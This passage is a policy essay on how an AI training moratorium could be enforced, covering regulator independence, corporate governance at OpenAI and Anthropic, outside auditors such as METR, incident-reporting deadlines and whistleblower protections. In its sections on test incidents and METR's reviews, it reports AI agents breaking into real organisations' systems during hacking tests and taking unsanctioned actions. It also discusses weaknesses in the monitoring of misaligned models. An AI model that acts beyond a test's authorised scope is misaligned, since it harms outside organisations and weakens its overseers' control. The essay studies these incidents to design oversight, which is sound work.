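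Democracies have this problem too. Ireland hosts the European headquarters of several American technology companies, and under EU privacy law its Data Protection Commission is their lead regulator across the EU. In December 2020 the commission sent the other member states' regulators a draft decision to fine WhatsApp between €30 million and €50 million. Several of them objected, a European board settled the dispute in 2021, and the fine rose to €225 million. The commission has always denied favouring the companies, but the board could intervene only because the commission had to share its draft with the other regulators before making it final. An AI treaty could borrow that rule by requiring national regulators to show their foreign counterparts draft decisions on suspected violations.

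### Competence and outside inspection instead

The red-team post proposes replacing independence with competence, openness and outside inspection, on the model of China's civil nuclear industry. China's National Nuclear Safety Administration licenses and inspects the plants, the China Atomic Energy Authority deals with foreign partners, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends inspectors. Neither Chinese body is independent of the government, yet China has built dozens of reactors without a serious accident.

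China's nuclear safety record is good evidence that a regulator can be competent without being independent, but much weaker evidence about cheating by the state. As a recognised nuclear-weapon power, China has an agreement with the IAEA that covers only the civilian facilities it chooses to offer, and the agency inspects just a few of those. The military programme is exempt. A moratorium that also exempted military laboratories would miss the place where a government would most likely hide a prohibited training run. China also has a strong reason to want safe reactors, since an accident would happen on Chinese soil, whereas it might see a secret lead in AI as worth having.

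Openness has been the weaker part of the model. In June 2021 CNN reported that Framatome, the French company that helped build the Taishan nuclear plant in Guangdong, had written to the US government about a leak of radioactive gas inside a reactor. Framatome accused the Chinese safety authority of raising the permitted radiation levels outside the plant to keep it running. The authority replied that it had changed only a limit for gases in the reactor's cooling water, and that nothing had escaped. The operator shut the reactor for repairs at the end of July. The authority may well have been right about the danger, but the public learned of the problem through a foreign contractor, and a Chinese AI laboratory under a moratorium might have no such contractor to reveal a problem.

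The post's more original idea is that, if the leadership took AI safety seriously, the Communist Party's committees inside companies and research institutes could watch for violations from within, and defying them would be risky. Two studies offer some support. One links greater involvement by Party members to more open food-safety regulation, and the other links it to more credible corporate governance. But both studies concern ordinary rules that the Party wanted companies to follow. In private firms, the committee's secretary is often one of the company's own managers, who would gain from the training run that the committee was supposed to report. Committees also report upwards within the Party, so foreign states would learn of a violation only if the Party chose to tell them.

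The main objection to relying on central control is that the chain of command that could stop a rogue laboratory in ten days could also move its staff to a military site and order everyone to keep quiet. The post's author sees this danger and is unsure whether more Party involvement would be wise. That probably depends on what China's leaders want. If they want the halt, central control will hold local officials and companies to it better than an independent agency with little standing could. If they have secretly abandoned it, no Chinese body will stop them, and other states will need their own means of finding out.

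Since *Slaughter*, much the same is true of the United States, though American courts, journalists and state governments would make an order harder to keep secret. Neither country could safely treat the other's regulator as a guarantee. Independence would still help when a government neither fully supports the moratorium nor deliberately cheats, for example when one ministry wants an exemption and the head of government is undecided. A regulator with a fixed-term head and a right to publish can make the exemption embarrassing, and firing that head is a public act that rivals will notice. A treaty could require each state to notify the treaty body, with reasons, whenever it dismisses a senior regulator or overrules an order to halt. This would leave the American president's power of removal intact and would not require China to create an independent agency.

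## Oversight inside AI companies

No regulator will have enough inspectors to sit beside every engineer. A moratorium would therefore need people inside each company to count the computation and stop a run that went too far, which means policing their own employer. Governments already ask this of staff in banks and listed companies. The laws they use suggest what a moratorium statute could require:

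- a named senior person who answers to the regulator for the company's compliance;
- a record of every training run, with its purpose, the computation used and who approved it;
- a committee that can stop a run without the chief executive's consent;
- an internal audit department that reports to the board;
- personal liability for anyone who knowingly gives the regulator a false figure.

Since 2016, British banks have had to give regulators a written statement of what each senior manager is responsible for. If something goes wrong in a manager's area, regulators can fine or ban the manager for not taking reasonable steps to prevent it, and they do not have to prove fraud.

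Criminal liability is harder to use. After the accounting fraud at the energy company Enron, the US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, under which a chief executive who wilfully certifies false accounts can go to prison for up to 20 years. The first chief executive charged under it, Richard Scrushy of the hospital company HealthSouth, was acquitted in 2005. Five of the company's former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty, but the defence argued that they had hidden the fraud from him. An AI executive could likewise claim to have trusted the engineers' numbers, so a moratorium law would do better to copy the British duty and reserve prison for executives proven to have lied. California already forbids the largest AI developers from making false statements about catastrophic risks, but the company pays the penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation.

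### One training run, three lines of control

Many large companies organise their controls in "three lines", a model promoted by the Institute of Internal Auditors. The people who do the work are responsible for doing it lawfully, separate compliance staff check them, and internal auditors check the compliance staff.

A company that trains a model with 20 billion weights on 6.7 trillion tokens (fragments of text) would use about 8 × 10²³ FLOP, since training takes roughly six operations per weight per token. MIRI's draft treaty would require official approval for this run but would not ban it, because the ban starts at 10²⁴ FLOP. A thousand H100 chips working at 40% of their peak speed would finish the run in 23 days. If the team let it continue for another week, it would pass the limit on day 29 and break the treaty.

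The training team enters the plan in the company's record, and the team's manager signs for the figure. If the model is still improving on day 23, the engineers will want to keep training it and may be tempted to log the extra week as a new experiment.

Compliance staff should not rely on the training team's figures for how much computing a training run uses. They can multiply the number of chips by the hours each one ran, compare the result with the electricity used, and look for earlier runs that the law counts towards the same model. They also need the technical access to stop a run themselves, because otherwise they can only ask the head of research to stop it.

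The internal auditors pick past runs at random, recalculate the totals from the raw logs and look for chips that the company owns but hasn't recorded. They also check whether the compliance staff have ever refused anything. Their report goes straight to the board's audit committee, so no executive can soften it first.

The committee with the power to stop a training run may be slow to meet and reluctant to vote. The company can address this by programming the cluster to end the job once it has used the approved amount of compute, and requiring a vote to extend it. An absent member or a tied vote would then end the run.

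The three lines of defence model has a poor record in banking. In 2013 a British parliamentary commission on banking standards concluded that it had promoted "a wholly misplaced sense of security". The commission found that risk, compliance and audit staff had lacked the status to challenge the people who earned the profits. Compliance staff in an AI company would have the same difficulty challenging its top researchers.

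OpenAI's staff failed to stop a dangerous test in 2026 despite noticing warning signs. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the company's restructuring, has reconstructed the events. On 27 June, responders traced suspicious activity by AI agents to a test of hacking skills, but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI patched it and resumed such tests three days later, and the agents went on to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's software for monitoring the models' reasoning was not running on the tests.

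### Whether a board can overrule a chief executive

A company's board can dismiss its chief executive. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board belonged to a non-profit that controlled the business, and its duty was to OpenAI's mission rather than to investors. Four of its six members voted to remove Altman, and a law firm's review later found that they had acted within their powers.

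After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, Microsoft, the company's largest investor, offered jobs to him and any colleagues who followed. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept. Many of them had been about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, which the crisis put at risk. Altman returned four days after his dismissal, and most of the directors who had removed him left, as Stokel-Walker (2026) recounts in *As Anthropic Goes Public*.

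The review attributed the dispute to a breakdown in trust, and it was not clearly about safety. The directors also explained themselves so poorly that staff had little reason to side with them. Even so, a board that could not keep a chief executive out for a week would probably have struggled to keep a training run stopped for a year. A moratorium would help such a board in one respect, because staff could not threaten to continue the run at another company, as OpenAI's staff could with Microsoft, if it were illegal everywhere.

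### OpenAI after its restructuring

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must also pursue a stated public purpose. OpenAI's non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept 26% of the shares. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, the foundation alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them. On safety and security questions, the directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits.

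The OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards "up to and including halting the release" of a model, even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds. That clause does not mention training, which is what a moratorium concerns. But the memorandum also promises the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security, and the committee's remit includes model development, so it could probably block a training run. Outsiders cannot be sure because OpenAI has not published the contract that defines the right.

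Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that it had twice formally requested a delay to a model and had met no pushback. His testimony is better evidence of the committee's influence than a charter would be. However, Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the committee has its own staff, and all its members are part-time.

Most decisions do not come to the committee as disputes. OpenAI (2025) described a Safety Advisory Group of employees that evaluates risks and advises leadership. According to Stokel-Walker, Altman or a designated substitute then decides whether a model is safe enough to release.

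The foundation and the company also have nearly the same directors. For most of the first year, Kolter was the only foundation director without a seat on the company's board. Delaware's attorney general had required at least two such directors within a year, according to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, became the second in September 2026 and joined the safety committee. He wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. So the foundation does appoint people willing to criticise the company. But its stake in the company was worth close to $200 billion that month and pays for its charitable work, which gives even an independent director some reason to fear a long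 halt.

Employees who check their company's work have less protection than directors. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the safety committee and two other oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that OpenAI had fired all three of them from safety jobs and that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak. The letter gives only their side of a disputed event. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that in July 2026 OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks, but OpenAI insists that the team remains. A moratorium law could require a company to get the regulator's consent before dismissing its head of compliance or closing the compliance department.

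### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic, whose shares began trading publicly in November 2026, divides control between a trust and its founders. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October for the share sale, describes the Long-Term Benefit Trust as an independent body whose trustees have no financial interest in the company. A special share lets the trust elect and remove a majority of the directors, currently four of seven. A second special share, held by a company that the seven co-founders own, carries 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the choice of the other directors.

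Anthropic’s founders vote their share as a group. If most of them cannot agree, the share’s votes are divided in the same proportions as public shareholders’ votes, and the share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

The trustees cannot order anyone to stop a training run. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the filing says they have no authority over daily management or strategy. To stop one, they would have to persuade or replace the directors they had chosen, and the directors would then have to instruct or dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei. Shortly before the filing, a Wall Street Journal article, published in German by Bilanz as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt*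 (2026), reported that the trust could also block important decisions, but under terms Anthropic had not disclosed.

In early October the directors chosen by the trust did not hold a majority on the board. The pseudonymous loops (2026) noted in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that one of the four seats the trust fills was empty, because Jay Kreps had resigned in May and the trust had not yet named a successor. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three others. The chief executive, Amodei, breaks ties unless he has a conflict of interest, so he could have used his casting vote to defeat a motion to halt a run. He could not have used it on a motion to dismiss him, but a tied motion would have failed anyway.

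Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that Anthropic's founders can overrule its trust if the employees join them. The same kind of alliance between leaders and staff defeated OpenAI's board in 2023 by threatening a walkout, but at Anthropic it would have a formal route and would not need the threat. It could protect a cautious company from reckless trustees as easily as it could protect a reckless company from cautious ones. Mowshowitz also considers the trust a body for good governance more than for AI safety. Its four members in October were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist.

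KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story, reports that the safety and risk committee of Anthropic's board consists of the chief executive of the drug maker Novartis and a former White House official. Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, told the journalist Chris Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule leaving the release of a dangerous model to the board. In October 2024 Anthropic put Jared Kaplan, a co-founder who was also its chief science officer, in charge of overseeing its safety policy. A moratorium statute should forbid one person from holding both jobs, since the head of research has the most to lose from a halt.

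Anthropic's directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the public benefit, a weaker duty than OpenAI's directors have on safety questions. The difference would matter less under a moratorium, because both companies are incorporated in Delaware, where directors may not knowingly break the law for profit.

| Person or body | Could they halt a training run? | Who could remove them? |
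|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's chief executive | Yes | The company's board |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Probably, through its approval right | The foundation's board |
| OpenAI Foundation's board | Yes, by replacing the company's directors | Its own members |
| Anthropic's chief executive | Yes | The company's board |
| Anthropic's trustees | Only by persuading or replacing directors | Fellow trustees, who hold elections every year |

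In both companies, the chief executive can stop a training run with an email. Anyone else would have to win a contested vote or rely on an untested contract, and the run would continue in the meantime.

### What a halt would cost

Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion in the future, mostly on computing and infrastructure, according to Fortune's report on a filing of 2 November 2026. That is about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate of $17 billion a quarter. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) puts leases for computing and infrastructure alone at $417 billion. A halt would not waste all of this spending, because the same chips can serve customers. But Anthropic needs enormous growth to meet these commitments, and it expects that growth to come from better models. By Mowshowitz's reading, the core of its business plan is to have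 AI improve AI, and it tells investors that it will lose to rivals if it fails. *A Narrow Path* would ban using AI to improve AI.

The people who would decide on a halt also own shares in the company, which gives them a financial motive to avoid one. Each co-founder's 240 million shares would be worth around $21 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation that Reuters expected. The co-founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which weakens that motive but does not remove it.

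Each company also says it worries about what its rivals would do. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company but will not slow down alone. Altman told the UN Security Council in September that OpenAI would slow down, and he called for global standards (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*). OpenAI had already shown that a company can stop voluntarily, at least briefly. It paused some training and testing over the summer, when its Astra model neared the level of hacking skill that the company classes as critical, and restarted its largest training run on 28 August.

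Axios reported on 24 November 2026 that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back. Neither company promised to stop training. According to Korbak and colleagues, 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition, Pacing the Frontier. OpenAI staff put their chief executive back in office in 2023, and staff might one day use the same power to demand a pause.

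### The companies' own plans for slowing down

On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, according to The Next Web.

Their suggested yardstick, from OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text and is lower for better models. If the model gave probability *p* to the token that came next, the surprisal of that token is −ln *p*, and perplexity is *e* raised to the average surprisal. A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

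A compute threshold has to fall as algorithms improve, but a perplexity limit could stay the same because perplexity would reflect the improvement directly. However, measuring perplexity requires access to the model and a test text that the company has never used for training, whereas inspectors can count chips from outside.

Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December. He published the company's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also argued that limiting perplexity would push companies towards reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. This is a serious objection, because such training can make a model much better at hacking or research without making it better at predicting text. A company at the perplexity limit could therefore use reinforcement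 learning to keep making its models more capable.

The OpenAI proposal is a plan for managed progress, with limits that would move as safeguards improved. As a private agreement, it would lack penalties for a company that left. American antitrust law might forbid competitors to agree to hold back their products unless Congress made an exception. A statute could solve both problems, and companies that have publicly asked for limits would find it awkward to oppose one.

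### Boeing and the 737 MAX

A regulator short of experts may be tempted to let a company's employees certify the company's own work. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long done this with aircraft makers. About 1,500 Boeing employees could act on the agency's behalf while Boeing paid their salaries, and a few dozen FAA officials supervised them.

Boeing's 737 MAX entered service in 2017 with new software, MCAS, that could push the nose down if a sensor indicated that the plane was climbing too steeply. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. Boeing made it much more powerful during development, but key FAA officials did not learn of the change. Boeing also persuaded the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The company had a commercial reason to keep pilot training short, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if pilots needed simulator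 sessions.

After an 18-month investigation, a committee of the US House of Representatives reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly in a simulator in 2012. The pilot had judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react within about four seconds. Some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that they told the agency. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of the representatives who answered had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

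Faulty sensor readings triggered the software on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

The FAA had used delegation for decades while flying became far safer, and delegation gave the agency expertise it could not afford to hire. It failed at Boeing when a design change was costly to disclose, and an AI regulator would most need the truth in the same situation. The crashes revealed the fault within two years, but a training run that passed the legal limit might leave no visible damage. An AI regulator could let company staff prepare the evidence, but its own staff should count the computation.

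Few individuals were punished. Boeing agreed in 2021 to pay $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge, most of it as compensation to airlines. The only person to stand trial, a former chief technical pilot, was acquitted in 2022. A law passed in December 2020 gave the FAA the power to approve the company employees who represent it and made it illegal for managers to interfere with them.

In 2021 a Delaware court let Boeing's shareholders sue the company's directors because, among other failings, the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and no regular process for discussing it. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid. The boards of OpenAI and Anthropic have the same duty to monitor their companies' most important legal risks. Under a moratorium, directors who never asked for their company's record of training runs could expect a similar lawsuit.

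### Pinduoduo

In 2023, security researchers discovered that versions of the Chinese shopping app Pinduoduo, which had about 750 million monthly users, exploited weaknesses in the Android operating system. The app could spy on other apps, read private messages and resist removal. Google suspended it from its app store that March, and the security company Kaspersky confirmed finding malicious code. Pinduoduo denied that the app was malicious.

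Pinduoduo employees told CNN that the company had set up a team of about 100 engineers and product managers in 2020 to find the weaknesses and profit from them. The team at first targeted users in rural areas and small towns, and avoided Beijing and Shanghai, to reduce the risk of exposure. If that account is right, a large group worked on the project for almost three years, and nobody with the power to stop it did so. Pinduoduo's parent company was listed on Nasdaq, whose rules require an audit committee of independent directors.

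The Pinduoduo case is often cited, with reason, as an example of weak internal oversight in Chinese technology companies, but no public account shows whether compliance staff objected and were overruled or never knew. If senior managers ordered the work, a compliance department that answered to them could have done little, in China or anywhere else. Outsiders caught Pinduoduo because anyone could download the app and examine its code, but they cannot examine a model that a laboratory never releases.

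## How regulators learn what companies are doing

To learn about an unreleased model, a regulator has to rely on people who have been inside the company. Outside auditors can publish what they find, managers can report incidents, and employees can talk without permission. Research on corporate fraud gives a rough idea of how useful each source is. The economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of them, auditors 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which is responsible for policing such fraud, 7%. Journalists, investors and other regulators also uncovered many. Investors look for fraud because it costs them money, but an illegal training run might raise the share price, so an AI regulator would probably depend even more on auditors and employees.

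### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, examined Anthropic's safety claims several times in 2026. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning aims or behaviour that their developers did not intend. The company said that the models probably had no strong hidden abilities, that their known faults would do little harm, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the damage from most other faults.

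On 20 October, METR published its assessment of that argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk in July had been low, but they credited this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and much less to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

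That last finding matters most to a regulator, because anyone who read only the public version would have trusted the monitoring too much. The review also appeared about three months after the period it covered, and a conclusion that depends on a model's limited capabilities may not hold for the next model.

Anthropic could have vetoed the October review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues say they changed none of their conclusions during the company's checks. Even an unused veto is a problem, because the public might never hear of a review that a company suppressed.

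The terms have since improved. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six METR staff company computers, desks and nearly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk team. Anthropic cannot veto the risk analysis they publish, according to a Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026).

Wider access came with heavier redaction in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it listed the important evidence that it could not discuss. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section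 in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk in July had been low, but thought that the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Companies have a legitimate reason to hide research secrets from rivals, and a moratorium law could protect those secrets by sending the full audit to the regulator and publishing a redacted version. *A Narrow Path* would also ban AI that improves AI, which would be harder to enforce because officials would need to answer the question METR investigated in its November assessment. Even with its access, METR reported that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. Both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it, so a prosecutor could do little with such evidence.

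Ajeya Cotra, an AI safety researcher, thinks the talk of auditing is premature for a similar reason. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, and that companies do not make standardised claims about risk that an auditor could confirm or refute. This is a strong objection to auditing safety cases, but a weaker one to auditing a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, where the auditor would mostly check chip logs and electricity bills.

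### Who chooses the auditor

Six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) must hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By the same date, they must form internal teams to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, when each company should also aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance.

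The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The commitments are voluntary and follow from a September accord that President Trump called "morally binding", according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The White House announced no means of enforcing the accord. A company could keep its promise to hire an auditor by hiring one on 30 December and giving it no work until summer.

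Each company also chooses its own auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sums up this part of the problem as "who audits the AI auditors?" and sees a giant loophole in the accord. Desai's firm sells AI assessments and would gain from rules on who may carry them out, but the question is fair. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $52 million from Enron, more than half of it for work other than auditing, and approved accounts that turned out to be fraudulent. Congress responded by creating a public board that inspects audit firms and can fine or ban them, but no such board exists for AI auditing.

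The newsletter article *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. The article also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. An accountant with similar ties to a client might have to decline the job.

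The social ties do not seem to have kept METR from voicing criticism. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, on the company's February report, found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, and the October review was not flattering either. The company's power to revoke access is the more serious defect. Anthropic's Dario Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank cannot remove its supervisors.

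An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested whether auditors report more accurately when the companies they inspect don't hire them. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan found that these auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, when 59% actually did. For a random half of 473 plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to pass a plant that was over the limit, and the plants cut their pollution.

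*Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (Dunne, 2026) reports that Illinois has the only American law requiring an independent outside audit of AI companies' safety practices. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. An auditor that is legally independent of a company may still want the company to hire it again, so a moratorium statute should not let companies choose their auditors. The regulator could appoint the auditor, pay it from a levy on the companies and recalculate a sample of its totals. Randomly assigning auditors to companies would make little difference with six companies and a handful of competent auditors.

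### The test incidents of 2026

During hacking tests in 2026, models from several developers entered the systems of real organisations. These cases are the best evidence so far of how quickly AI companies notice and disclose embarrassing incidents, although none involved breaking a limit on training.

Anthropic disclosed three incidents on 30 July. Staff had found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, the logs of what a model did during a test, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). In August, while collecting material to share with METR, staff noticed that the scan had missed some transcripts. They found a fourth incident, which had happened in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. It disclosed the fourth incident and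 the results of the wider search on 9 September.

The fourth incident went unnoticed for six to eight months, but Anthropic published it between nine and 39 days after finding it. Anthropic discovered all four incidents itself and notified the affected organisations, but it might have missed the January one for much longer if it had not been preparing for an outside review.

The UK AI Security Institute, an outside tester, was faster. It tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in July and published its report on 4 August, so at most five weeks passed between the incident and disclosure. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. The institute had no product to sell, but it also had far fewer transcripts to read, 43 rather than 141,000.

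Meta and Google have also confirmed hacking by their models. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during a test, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

Even when a company reports an incident promptly, it decides how to explain what happened. Anthropic wrote to Congress that a misconfiguration explained its incidents better than "misaligned goals" did. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), it later retreated from the letter, and Amodei agreed that the company could have handled it better. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), dated 31 August, Anthropic attributed the incidents to poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Legislators who had seen only the letter would have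 thought the problem was a misconfiguration. An incident law should require companies to hand over the logs with their explanation.

### Deadlines and definitions

California, New York and Illinois require developers of the largest models to report critical safety incidents to the state, according to an August 2026 comparison by KPMG. The EU's AI Act requires incident reports to the European Commission "without undue delay", and a voluntary code of practice, which Meta has refused to sign, sets the deadlines in days.

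| Law | To whom the developer reports | How soon | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
| New York, from January 2027 | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| European Union | European Commission | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

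California's law would probably not have covered Anthropic's four incidents. Three of its four kinds of critical incident require a death, an injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth requires a model to deceive its developer to escape controls, and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment. A moratorium law would have to require companies to report crossing the limit even if no harm had occurred and the model had never left the company.

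A 15-day reporting deadline would also be too long. In the last section's example, a training run on a thousand H100 chips passes 10²⁴ FLOP on day 29. If compliance staff noticed at once but took the full 15 days to report it, and nobody stopped the run, it would reach about 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP before the regulator heard of it. With New York's 72-hour deadline, the total would be about 1.1 × 10²⁴. The law should also require the company to stop the run immediately, which would make the reporting deadline less critical.

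None of these deadlines would have helped with the January incident, because they run only from when the company finds out or decides that an incident has occurred. A company can therefore postpone its duty to report by not looking for incidents. Lawmakers could prevent this by requiring automatic logs and regular scans, and by making the deadlines run from when a company following those rules would have known.

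The American penalties are trivial for a large developer. Anthropic, for example, takes in $1 million about every eight minutes at its third-quarter rate. Personal liability is a greater deterrent. In 2022 a jury convicted Uber's former head of security, Joe Sullivan, of obstructing a federal investigation by hiding a data breach that affected 57 million people. He received probation, but other security chiefs noticed the conviction.

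Heavier penalties for the underlying breach can also discourage companies from reporting it, unless an honest report reduces the penalty. American aviation has handled this well since 1976 by letting pilots report their mistakes to a confidential system that NASA runs for the aviation regulator. If a pilot files within ten days and the violation was accidental, the regulator generally waives the penalty. People have filed more than two million reports. A moratorium could offer similar leniency to a company that exceeded the limit by miscounting, stopped, and reported within three days. The leniency should not extend to a company that kept the weights, because companies could then pass off deliberate violations as miscounts.

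### Employees who speak without permission

Companies must report incidents, but ordinary employees rarely have a legal duty to tell a regulator anything. They can usually stay silent without consequence, and reporting can end their careers. In the fraud study, 82% of the named employees said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or seen their duties change significantly.

AI companies have also pressured employees not to speak out. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, the company asked him to sign an agreement never to criticise it. He refused, although he stood to lose shares he valued at about $1.7 million. OpenAI dropped the practice after it became public, and he kept the shares.

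Companies may also ignore warnings from their own staff. According to Duball, The New York Times, which had seen internal emails, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had ignored security concerns its staff raised months before its agents broke into Hugging Face. A regulator with a working channel for employees might have learned of those concerns in time to act on them.

Since January 2026, California's law on frontier AI has protected whistleblowers whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. They may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a superior if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or poses a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk. The law may not protect an engineer who runs the training cluster, even though that engineer would be the first to see an oversized run. Large developers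 must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports.

New York's AI law has no whistleblower section, so employees there depend on the state's general labour law, which protects reports of lawbreaking or of a substantial danger to public health or safety. Under that law, an employee must usually try to tell the employer before going to a public body. This would be a poor rule for a moratorium, because a warning gives the company time to delete logs. Illinois employees can rely on the state's general Whistleblower Act, which covers reports to government agencies about suspected lawbreaking and public dangers.

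A moratorium would strengthen these general laws without amending them. An engineer who thinks a training run is reckless now has to prove something about its danger, because the run itself is legal. If training above 10²⁴ FLOP were a crime, the engineer would need only a reasonable belief that the run exceeded the limit. California's older labour law would then protect any employee, not just risk staff, who reported the run to an American government agency.

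The European Union has the broadest whistleblower protection. Its 2019 directive has applied explicitly to the AI Act since August 2026. It covers contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees. They can report to the authorities without telling the company first, and if the company punishes them, it must prove it had another reason. They may go public if the authorities fail to act in time or if the public is in imminent danger. The Commission has run an anonymous reporting channel for AI since November 2025.

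American federal law has no equivalent for AI. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect employees and contractors who report violations or security weaknesses to regulators or Congress. Those who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back with double back pay. The Great American AI Act, by Dunne's account, essentially proposed to make the three states' rules federal. That would have extended both the protections and the gaps in those rules to the whole country.

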